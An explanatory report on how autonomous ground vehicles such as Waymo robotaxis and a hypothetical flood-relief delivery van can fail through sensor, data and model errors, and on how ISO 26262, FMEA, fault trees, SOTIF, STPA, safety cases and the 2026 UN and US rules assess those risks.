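# Technical Risks of Autonomous Ground Vehicles with Limited Human Oversight: Sensor, Data and Model Failures

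## How these vehicles make decisions and where errors enter

An autonomous ground vehicle is a land vehicle or robot that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves without a person driving it. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind, and delivery vehicles and some rescue robots work similarly. Many run under limited human oversight, meaning people set the task and answer occasional questions but do not watch or approve each decision. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the American robotaxi company had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. By the end of November, the driverless fleet numbered 4,488. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all of them after some drove into closed freeway lanes and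 failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Because so few people monitor these vehicles, each vehicle has to catch most of its own mistakes. How well it can do that depends on how it turns sensor readings into movement, which a hypothetical example can illustrate.

A town is flooding, and an emergency coordinator sends a driverless van to take drinking water to a shelter. The coordinator enters the address of a school, marks the delivery urgent and moves on to other work. The van has cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and a stored map of the town, and it receives weather alerts and road closure reports over a data link. The shortest route passes under a railway bridge, where water has begun to collect. Nobody is on board, and a remote operator will respond only if the van sends a request for help.

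Heavy rain and local flooding of this sort led Waymo to suspend its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Several of its cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

### From sensor reading to steering

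As the van nears the bridge, each sensor picks up different information about the scene. In the usual arrangement, described in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust that would blind a camera. Because the sensors overlap, one may still register an object that another has missed.

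Perception software then turns the readings into things: a parked car, a cyclist, a stretch of road that the van can drive on. For camera images this usually means a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from many examples. Engineers therefore have no written rule for what a cyclist looks like that they could check. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, point out that these networks produce false positives (a pedestrian where there is only street furniture) and false negatives, the obviously hazardous kind being an obstacle labelled as drivable road. The network may attach a confidence figure to its answer, such as 93 per cent for a pedestrian. These figures often lack a sound statistical basis and tend to be too high for inputs that were rare in training, which probably include deep water under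 a railway bridge.

Localisation means working out where the van is on its map. The software matches current sensor readings against stored features, but some places have few distinctive features to match. Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* gives the example of a straight road with few junctions, which appears on radar as two strong parallel lines that look much the same along their whole length. Other vehicles can also hide the kerb that a laser-based system uses to judge its sideways position, as presumably would floodwater.

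Prediction estimates where everything that moves will be over the next few seconds. It uses the labels from perception to forecast a cyclist's movement differently from a parked car's, so a wrong label can produce a wrong forecast. Molloy and McDermid cite the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, as a case in which this was a factor.

Planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software converts them into steering, braking and acceleration. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, groups these functions by timescale. Operational functions, such as braking for a sudden hazard, work on a scale of milliseconds, and tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or deciding to overtake, work on a scale of seconds. The van at the bridge makes a tactical decision when it chooses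 whether to drive through the water, stop short of it or turn back.

A vehicle need not have a separate program for each of these stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a model trained on both images and language, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Waymo is a competitor, and its own post on the subject gives no figures for the comparison,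 so this is little more than a company's opinion. Errors are easier to investigate when a system produces an explicit list of objects, because investigators can inspect that list afterwards, while a pure end-to-end network may show them only that the steering was wrong.

### Why the planner cannot check its picture of the world

A vehicle's world model is its continuously updated internal picture of the road, the traffic and its own condition. The planner has to treat this picture as true because, in Molloy and McDermid's words, "it has no alternative source against which to check the model". If the model shows wet tarmac under the bridge where there is actually deep water, even a planner with no defects will drive the van into it.

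Every world model is slightly wrong, because signals take time to arrive and sensors have finite resolution. Molloy and McDermid reserve the term "hazardous internal system state" for a world model that differs significantly from reality. The term also covers the vehicle's model of itself. If a van's brakes have weakened but its world model shows them as sound, the van will plan to stop in a shorter distance than its brakes allow.

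Manufacturers add checks to reduce errors. Combining data from several sensors removes some errors before the planner receives the merged result. Waymo also runs what it calls an independent validation layer, a separate system that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a backstop when a path risks a collision. This layer should catch bad plans, but it is less clear whether it catches perception errors. According to Waymo's 2025 account, the same model that drives the vehicle also identifies the objects and road features that make validation possible. A check that relies on them cannot detect a collision with an object the model missed.

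### Alerts, closures and requests

The van also acts on environmental data from outside sources (weather alerts, road closures, flood reports). This data describes places beyond the range of the van's sensors, early enough for the van to choose another route. But it goes out of date quickly in a flood, and the van usually cannot check a report until it reaches the location.

User requests enter the decision process at a level above the driving task. A request sets the destination, order or priority, and the European regulation's definition of the driving task excludes trip scheduling and the selection of destinations. A vehicle can therefore perform the entire driving task correctly and still deliver water to the wrong school.

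Requests also come from more than one person. *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) models a fleet of driverless taxis in which passengers confirm a drop-off point or demand an emergency stop, while staff at an operations centre dispatch cars, set a target area or place waypoints along a route. People can get any of these wrong. The coordinator's "urgent" label is a subtler case because it contains no false statement. If the van's software accepts more risk for urgent jobs, the label changes how the van behaves at the bridge.

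### Sensor faults, data faults and model errors

A sensor fault occurs when a sensor gives a missing, late or wrong reading because of damage, a blockage, misalignment or conditions beyond its physical limits. Gadd lists lens flare and matter stuck to the lens among the well-documented troubles of cameras. If mud covers part of the van's front camera, the water under the bridge may never show up in the image that the perception software receives. Molloy and McDermid note that total failure of a camera is now rare. Intermittent failures are less well controlled, and software has difficulty identifying some of them while the vehicle is running. (European law uses the bare word "fault" more narrowly, for an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. It counts fog, rain and sunlight as "operational disturbances", so a camera that low sun has blinded has no fault in the legal sense.)

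A data fault is an error in training data, maps, outside feeds or user requests, rather than in the vehicle's own sensor readings. In May 2026, flash floods in Atlanta trapped a Waymo car and delayed several others. Waymo monitors National Weather Service alerts to plan for floods, but Claims Journal (2026) reported that the car reached the flooded road before the service had issued any, so the alerts gave the fleet no warning to plan with.

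A model error is a wrong output from a learned or programmed component whose inputs were good enough to produce a right one. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit but responded wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing by Waymo to the US road-safety regulator, records that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

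A bystander can't tell sensor, data and model failures apart when a car drives into water. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer whose taxi got stuck three times on one trip through the Atlanta storm, told her own newspaper, AJC (2026), that she was surprised the car "was not able to sense the water", which would be a sensor fault. Waymo pointed to the missing alert, a data fault. Given the San Antonio record, it is also possible that Knudsen's car detected the water and drove on anyway. She could not have told from the back seat which of these happened. The internal record may not isolate a single cause either. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars entered freeway construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

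The distinction between sensor, data and model failures matters most when someone has to repair the vehicle. Cleaning a lens does not correct a badly trained model, and a remedy for one kind of failure can make the vehicle more dependent on something else that can fail. After San Antonio, Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict when and where its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. This protected the cars from a model error by relying on outside data, but part of that data came too late in Atlanta a month later. AJC also asked how a car would respond to flooding unrelated to weather, such as from a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer.

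### Operating limits, safe stops and cascades

An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a vehicle is approved to operate. Draft UN rules would require manufacturers to describe it in terms of geography, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley (2026). These limits are harder to enforce than to write down, because conditions can worsen during a trip and a vehicle can obey a ban on flooded roads only if it detects the flooding.

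Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used, such as unfamiliar weather, places or objects. It can occur even within the vehicle's operational design domain. For example, a van may be approved for heavy rain even though its training images contain very little of it.

When a vehicle cannot continue safely, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which the European regulation defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". Stopping does not necessarily eliminate the risk, and it can create a new one if, for example, a van stops under the bridge while the water rises instead of on high ground before it. Correa-Jullian and colleagues assume that a recovery team will have to retrieve a vehicle stranded outside its domain.

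A cascade is a sequence in which one wrong output becomes the input to further wrong decisions. On the water run, for example, the report of a flooded underpass could arrive late, so the route still leads under the bridge. Mud on the lens could then hide the ripples, so perception labels the surface as wet road and the planner holds its speed. Each component after the first mistake may have worked correctly given its input. A risk rating has to estimate how likely such a chain is and how much harm would follow.

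### Who can step in

Whether anyone stops an error depends on who is in a position to notice it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts road vehicles into six levels of automation, mainly by what the person in the driver's seat must do. At Levels 0 to 2, that person must supervise constantly. SAE's chart, reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), labels this "You are driving", even when both feet are off the pedals. At Level 3, the person may attend to other things but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, and reaches a minimal risk condition without a driver's help. A Level 5 vehicle does the same without being restricted to particular conditions. Driverless taxis and the water van are Level 4 vehicles.

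People can still support a Level 4 vehicle remotely, in one of two roles that are easy to confuse. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice, which may include new goals for the vehicle but excludes the driving task. Waymo's remote assistance fits this definition. Its staff do not monitor cars continuously but respond when a car sends a question, and the car's software can use or reject the answer. Under the European regulation, the remote operator "shall not drive".

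Remote driving means that a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time. CCAM Taxonomy's *Remote driving* (2025), an EU-funded glossary that follows SAE on this point, states that this "is not driving automation". BSI defines remote driving more broadly and includes watching the road in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions, even if the person never touches a control.

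Signal delay is one reason to keep fast decisions on board. Waymo reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds in each direction for its US centres. At 40 mph, a car travels more than five metres in the time it takes an image to reach a person at the centre and a command to return, not counting the person's reaction time.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether remote staff are advising a car or driving it. Knudsen said that an agent had to reverse her taxi out of the water manually, while Waymo maintains that it does not rely on remote drivers. Both statements could be true if the agent proposed a path backwards and the car followed it. Remote staff can also give wrong advice. Every company that answered an inquiry by Senator Markey's office in 2026 said that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo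 car gave the office reason to doubt this.

A more basic limit of remote assistance is that the vehicle must request it. The safety researcher Philip Koopman described the danger in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* as a vehicle that fails to call when it should and "is driving confused without realizing it". The request for help depends on the same world model as the steering. At the railway bridge, that model represents the flood as a wet road, so the van doesn't request help, and the person in the control room, who might have recognised the flood at a glance, never receives the picture.

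## How a risk assessment is built

The manufacturer of the water van has to judge the danger of a flooded underpass long before any van reaches one. Safety engineers first identify hazards, which are situations that could hurt somebody, and then estimate the risk of each from how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Molloy and McDermid note that car makers normally also consider whether a person could still bring the situation under control.

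A risk assessment begins with identifying hazards. Molloy and McDermid describe three prompts that engineers apply to each function of a vehicle to do this. "Omission" means that the function does not act when needed, such as a van failing to brake before deep water. "Commission" means that it acts when it should not, such as the van braking hard for a harmless puddle when a lorry is close behind. "Incorrect" means that it acts wrongly, such as the van braking too gently to stop in time.

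The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a fuller version of this exercise. It came from the chemical industry, where engineers applied guidewords such as "more" and "less" to the flow through each pipe. Molloy and McDermid adapt it to the flow of data through a vehicle's perception system. The guidewords keep a team systematic, but a team that has never thought about standing water can go through all of them without mentioning it.

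### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, including their software. For its hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers assume that a malfunction has already happened in a particular driving situation, then give that situation three grades.

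Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (death or injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure describes how often the vehicle is in the situation. E1 is for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year, and E4 is for those that occur on almost every trip. Controllability describes how many people could still avoid the harm. At least 99 per cent could do so at C1, and fewer than 90 per cent at C3.

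The three grades together determine a rating. The lowest, QM (for "quality management"), means ordinary quality control is enough. The other four ratings are automotive safety integrity levels, which run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. For hazards of severity S3, the ratings are as follows.

| Exposure | C1, easily controlled | C2, normally controllable | C3, hard or impossible to control |
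|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very rare | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| E2, a few times a year | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| E3, monthly or more | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |
| E4, almost every trip | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

Suppose a failed sensor lets the van drive into the flooded underpass. The van carries nobody, so the engineers can justify a severity of S3 only by the danger to other people, such as a motorist wading away from a stalled car. In a driverless taxi, the danger to passengers would be reason enough. An ordinary delivery van rarely meets a flooded underpass, so the exposure is E1. There is no driver to brake, so the controllability is C3. Together, these ratings give ASIL A.

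If the manufacturer designs the van for flood relief instead, it will meet flooded roads on almost every job, which raises exposure to E4 and the rating to ASIL D. With the same sensor and flood, a driver on board who could easily stop the van would improve controllability to C1 and lower the rating by two levels, to ASIL B.

Exposure is the chance that the vehicle will be near a flooded underpass, not the chance that its sensor will fail. The exposure rating then determines how rare the manufacturer has to make that failure. Engineers choose the rating at the design stage, based on an assumption about how customers will use the vehicle. If a coordinator borrows an ordinary delivery van for flood relief, the manufacturer will have built its flood protection to ASIL A, but the job calls for ASIL D.

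The rating applies to a safety goal, such as keeping the van out of water deeper than 15 centimetres. For random hardware failures, ASIL D sets a target of less than one violation per 100 million operating hours, ten times stricter than the target for ASIL B or C. For software, a higher rating requires more rigorous design, review and testing. Neither requirement limits how often a trained network mistakes water for tarmac. That mistake is not caused by a worn-out component, and a trained network has no written specification to depart from, which Molloy and McDermid call a challenge for classical safety engineering.

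The controllability grade also suits these vehicles poorly, because the standard was written for vehicles with a driver. A manufacturer might argue that a remote operator should count as partial control and lower the rating. That argument is weak for the underpass, because the operator sees the water only if the van sends a request for help. *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (LaCelle and Hill, 2021), a paper for the American research organisation MITRE, had already concluded that functional safety combined with human oversight was not sufficient for automated driving.

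### Failure mode and effects analysis

A hazard rating determines how much protection is needed, but engineers still have to find out which parts could defeat that protection. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start by listing every component, then work out how each could fail and trace the consequences up to the whole vehicle. They record the results in a long spreadsheet. One row for the van, turned on its side and with illustrative scores, might look like this.

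| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and function | Front camera; supplies images of the road surface |
| Failure mode | Mud covers the lower part of the lens |
| Effect on perception | The image no longer shows the edge of the water |
| Effect on the vehicle | The van holds its speed and enters the underpass |
| Cause | Spray from a vehicle ahead; empty washer tank |
| Existing check | Software tests image sharpness at the start of each trip |
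| Severity, occurrence, detection | 10, 4, 7 |
| Action | Test sharpness throughout the trip; wash the lens; stop on high ground if washing fails |

Each score runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means the failure is hard to catch. Traditionally, engineers multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, here 10 × 4 × 7 = 280. If testing sharpness throughout the trip lowers the detection score to 3, the risk priority number falls to 120.

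Multiplying the scores has the well-known flaw that a rare but fatal failure with scores of 10, 2 and 5 gets the same 100 as a frequent nuisance with scores of 4, 5 and 5. In 2019, the American and German car industry associations AIAG and VDA published a handbook that replaces the multiplied score with a table of action priorities that gives the most weight to severity.

The scores may be the least useful part of the row. To fill it in, an engineer has to notice that the van tests its lens only at the start of a trip, before mud gets on it. FMEA is good at exposing such gaps, and an engineer would also use it to record a stuck valve in the washer or a loose cable.

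The table has a weakness because engineers normally consider one failure at a time. In the camera row, they assume that the lidar still works, and in the lidar row, they assume that the camera does. Each failure therefore looks tolerable because the other sensor would cover for it. A splash of mud that covers both sensors may not appear in any row.

### Fault trees and common-cause failure

A fault tree shows which combinations of events could cause an accident. Engineers start with the accident at the top, in this case "the van drives into deep water", and work down to its causes, which they connect with two kinds of gate. An AND gate means all the events beneath it must happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

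Suppose the van has two water detectors, one using the camera and the other using lidar, and each misses deep water once in 1,000 encounters. For the van to miss the water altogether, both must fail, which calls for an AND gate. If the misses are independent, the probabilities multiply:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

The multiplication is valid only if a miss by one detector does not make a miss by the other more likely. In general, the chance that both miss is the chance that the camera misses multiplied by the chance that the lidar misses *given that the camera has missed*. When a lorry has just thrown mud over the front of the van, the second chance is much higher than one in 1,000.

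This is a common-cause failure, the failure of several supposedly independent parts for one shared reason. Engineers often model it with a "beta factor", the share of each part's failures that come from a shared cause and disable all the parts together. If 10 per cent of misses share a cause, beta is 0.1 and the calculation has two pieces:

- misses from the shared cause: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- separate misses that happen to coincide: (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00000081

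The total is about 0.0001, or one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the mud. This is 100 times the estimate that assumes independence. A fleet that met deep water 10,000 times would have about one joint miss on average, while the estimate that assumes independence gives only a 1 per cent chance of any.

The arithmetic also affects which improvements are worth making. If engineers make the separate misses ten times rarer but do nothing about the mud, the joint figure stays at about one in 10,000. A third sensor behind the same bumper, however accurate, would barely change it because the same mud would cover that sensor too. A water gauge under the bridge that reports over the data link would lower the figure to about one in 100,000, even if the gauge missed one flood in ten, provided that it failed for unrelated reasons. The gauge may not be fully independent, however, because the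 storm that muddies the road can also cut the gauge's power or phone connection.

Mud on the lenses can make two detectors fail together, but it is visible. Two detectors with clean lenses can also fail together if their developers trained both on the same images and hardly any of those images showed floods. A shared clock, power supply or map can make both fail too.

Wrongly assuming that parts fail independently is especially harmful under ISO 26262, which allows engineers to split a demanding requirement between redundant parts. Two suitably designed ASIL B detectors can together meet an ASIL D goal, but only if they are sufficiently independent. A team that overlooks a shared cause of failure, such as mud covering both sensors, would overestimate the pair's reliability and also build each detector to a lower standard than the goal requires.

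Assessors often rely on judgement to set beta. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, includes a checklist that gives values of roughly 1 to 10 per cent for sensors. The checklist was designed for conventional hardware, with features such as separate cabling and different suppliers. It is not yet clear how well those values apply to two neural networks that process the same unusual input, such as a strange-looking puddle.

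A fault tree also shows which failures better sensors would not prevent. The van can enter floodwater because both detectors miss it OR because the planner continues after they detect it, as the planner in Waymo's car did in San Antonio before the flood recall. If the planner makes that mistake in one of every 1,000 detected floods, the total risk is about 0.0011 per encounter. Even perfect sensors would remove less than a tenth of that risk, because the rest comes from the planner.

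### Hazards in a vehicle with nothing broken

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It deals with cases that don't fit easily into an analysis of failed components, such as the planner's mistake, or a camera that works as its maker intended but can't show how deep the water is.

The two main terms in ISO 21448 are functional insufficiency and triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a limit in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. A triggering condition is an external circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. The Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, part of the documentation for an open-source driving system, applies both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to low-speed autonomous vehicles. Its example of a hazard source under ISO 26262 is a brake sensor that fails,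 and its example under ISO 21448 is a system that fails to detect a pedestrian in a specific environment. Analysts use fault trees and FMEA for the first kind of hazard source, and examine scenarios and triggering conditions for the second.

The triggering condition under the railway bridge could be still water in deep shade. The smooth surface can reflect laser pulses away from the van, so the lidar receives few points back, and the camera records a sharp reflection of the bridge. The insufficiency is that the perception software cannot recognise deep water from such readings. The van might run for years on dry roads without anyone noticing this insufficiency.

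The specification can be insufficient too. If the engineers required the van to "avoid flooded roads" without stating a depth, the software could pass every test of that requirement and still treat a road under 40 centimetres of water as passable. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which might include a coordinator marking every delivery urgent to make them all arrive sooner.

The standard divides the scenarios a vehicle could meet into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

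| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a shallow puddle in daylight, which the van crosses slowly | Area 2: brown floodwater at dusk, which the van has misjudged in tests |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: harmless combinations that nobody has tried | Area 3: the mirror-like underpass, for a team that has never tested one |

Engineers aim to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can reduce the risk from a known hazardous scenario by improving the detector, making the van drive more cautiously or excluding the scenario from the operational design domain, and then test whether the change worked. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through long drives in varied weather, simulations that combine conditions at random and reports of other companies' accidents. Each discovery moves a scenario from the unknown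 area to the known one, so successful testing can make the list of known hazards longer.

Developers cannot measure the unknown hazardous area directly, so they estimate it from how often driving reveals new hazardous scenarios. If the first 10,000 kilometres of driving in rain reveal twelve and the next 10,000 reveal two, the search is probably working. But this evidence covers only the rain and roads in the sample, and the rate might rise again in a town with different underpasses.

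### Unsafe control actions

In SOTIF analysis, engineers usually look for a weak point in the driving system and a condition that exposes it. But some accidents have no single weak point, because they arise from how sound parts and sensible people work together. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for such accidents. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers look for commands that would be dangerous in some context, rather than parts that could break, and then work out why someone or something might issue those commands.

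The analysis has four steps. The team first states the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed van, and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. For the water run, this includes the coordinator, the dispatch software, the van's planner, its brakes, the remote operator and whoever reports road closures. Third, the team examines each command for ways it could be unsafe. STPA defines four, shown below for the planner's command to stop.

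| Type of unsafe control action | Example at the bridge |
|---|---|
| The planner does not give the command | The van drives into deep water |
| The planner gives it in the wrong situation | The van stops at the lowest point while the water rises |
| The planner gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The van brakes when its front wheels are already in the water |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The van halts, loses its lidar returns from the smooth surface and drives on |

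The last step is to find scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. In one possible scenario, a gauge under the bridge reports the water depth every ten minutes, as designed. Its latest reading is 10 centimetres, below the van's limit of 15, so the dispatch software correctly approves the route. The van arrives nine minutes after the reading. Its cameras detect water but cannot measure depth, so the planner relies on the gauge, also as designed. The water has risen by 2 centimetres a minute since the reading, so the van drives into 28 centimetres, which in a strong current can be enough to carry a small vehicle away.

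This cascade happens without any part breaking. An FMEA of the gauge would show that it works, and a fault tree whose lowest events are all component failures could not represent the accident. The remedy is a constraint on the whole system. If the water is 10 centimetres deep and rising by 2 centimetres a minute, and the limit is 15 centimetres, a reading stays usable for (15 − 10) ÷ 2 = 2.5 minutes. After that, the planner has to treat the depth as unknown and either wait for a new reading or take another route.

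The diagram should also include people. The coordinator may mark a job urgent, believing that the van will refuse a dangerous road. The van's designers may have assumed that anyone who marks a job urgent has already weighed the danger. Both beliefs are reasonable, but together they mean that nobody decides whether the job justifies the risk. An engineer who studied only the van would be unlikely to find this problem, because it depends partly on what the coordinator believes.

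STPA can identify hundreds of unsafe actions from a small control diagram, but it does not assign probabilities that would help a team decide which to address first. It also depends on the diagram being complete. If the team leaves out the contractor who maintains the gauge, the analysis will contain no scenario in which the contractor forgets to recalibrate it.

### The safety case

The manufacturer then assembles its ratings, spreadsheets, trees, scenario lists and test results into a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

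The argument is structured as a tree. The top claim might be that the van will not enter water deeper than 15 centimetres anywhere in its operational design domain. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the two detectors together miss deep water less than once in 100,000 encounters, and each of those would rest on evidence. This layout makes weaknesses easier to find. If the evidence for the claim about the detectors is one test report for the camera and another for the lidar, a reviewer can object that neither report shows how often both miss the same flood.

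UL 4600 is the main standard for such safety arguments. Underwriters Laboratories, the American safety organisation, published it in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that it is concerned with the quality of the safety argument and does not prescribe a technology or a test. The third edition, of March 2023, added driverless lorries and is the newest listed in GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*.

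Two newer documents give guidance on parts of the argument. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including how developers select training data and justify their confidence in a learned model. A reviewer applying it to the van would check how many flooded roads appear in the training images. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems as a whole. ISO issues publicly available specifications (PAS) and technical specifications (TS) when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard.

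The older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, are still in use. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes them as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and presents UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as complementary frameworks that supply what is missing. In practice, a manufacturer would probably use all four, with the ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 analyses as evidence in the larger safety argument.

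The company that wants to sell the vehicle also writes its safety case, which is a weakness. The company's engineers have more reason to look for evidence that supports the top-level claim than for conditions, such as floods, that would refute it. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment partly for this reason, but the assessor can work only with what the company discloses and may know less about the vehicle than the people who built it.

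### What regulators required in 2026

Safety cases became a central part of international vehicle rules on 24 June 2026, when a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring its performance after deployment. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

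None of this sets a numerical limit. Sidley found only qualitative performance requirements in the draft text, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An authority assessing the water van would therefore have to decide for itself whether one joint miss in 10,000 floods is an unreasonable risk.

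Authorities may reach different decisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance meant to harmonise how they apply the rules, but this guidance was still in draft when the forum voted. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the regulations but, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

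Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, while an AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The forum adopted two instruments under different treaties, which may explain the difference. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Its treaty gives governments six months to object, which fits the January date. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which each participating country considers under its own law.

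The United States takes part only in the second treaty, and Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is instead working on a rule based on "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. As of July 2026, the agency had not yet asked for public comment on the competencies, and it hoped to finish before the end of President Trump's term. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency's most recent full guidance on automated driving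 dates from 2017.

Objective tests and safety cases have different weaknesses. An objective test for a flooded underpass needs a fixed depth, surface and light level, so a van that passes in daylight might fail in the shade of a bridge. A safety case can cover the shade, but its result depends on the reviewer's skill.

California already requires a safety case. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of the new rules on 28 April, with some provisions taking effect later. The rule text, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires applicants to describe a safety case with evidence on functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The first two correspond to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, although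 the article refers only to "relevant standards and best practices". The department may bring in outside experts to review the case.

A safety case also has to be updated when the vehicle or its operation changes. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a manufacturer in California needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, and the modification brings new safety-case and mileage requirements. Manufacturers must also certify that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their operational design domain. This is hard to certify for a domain that excludes flooded roads, because the van may fail to recognise them.

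### Unlisted hazards and unmeasured probabilities

If a fault tree omits a cause of failure, the calculation in effect gives that cause a probability of zero. The finished diagram doesn't show the omission, and the total at the top looks as precise as it would if the tree were complete. The standard UL 4600 has long lists of prompts for things a team might forget, but its scope statement, which GlobalSpec reproduces, describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". A team could follow every prompt about rain and rivers and still overlook flooding from a burst water main on a dry day.

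Many of the probabilities are guesses, even for hazards on the list. The joint-miss figure of one in 10,000 assumes a beta of 10 per cent. With a beta of 1 per cent it would be about one in 91,000, and with 30 per cent about one in 3,300. A manufacturer that had not measured how often mud blocks both sensors at once could defend any of these betas, and the choice might determine whether the van appears safe enough to sell.

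Even measured averages can mislead. Suppose each detector misses deep water once in 10,000 encounters in light rain but once in 100 in a downpour, and that a tenth of encounters happen in downpours. Each detector's average is still about one miss in 1,000. Multiplying the two averages gives a joint rate of one in a million, but the actual rate is about one in 100,000 because both detectors do badly in the same weather, even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather. During downpours, when the coordinator most needs the van, the joint rate is one in 10,000.

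Testing the complete vehicle would avoid some of these assumptions, but the mileage needed to show safety is, in the words of LaCelle and Hill, "unachievably large", and results from earlier miles may not apply after a software update. Testing the detectors alone is more manageable, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that both miss the same flood less than once in 10,000 encounters would still take about 30,000 representative encounters without a joint miss. Few manufacturers could stage that many floods, but any of them could smear mud on a camera and a lidar at the same time and count what the detectors miss. This would at least replace the guess about beta with a measurement.

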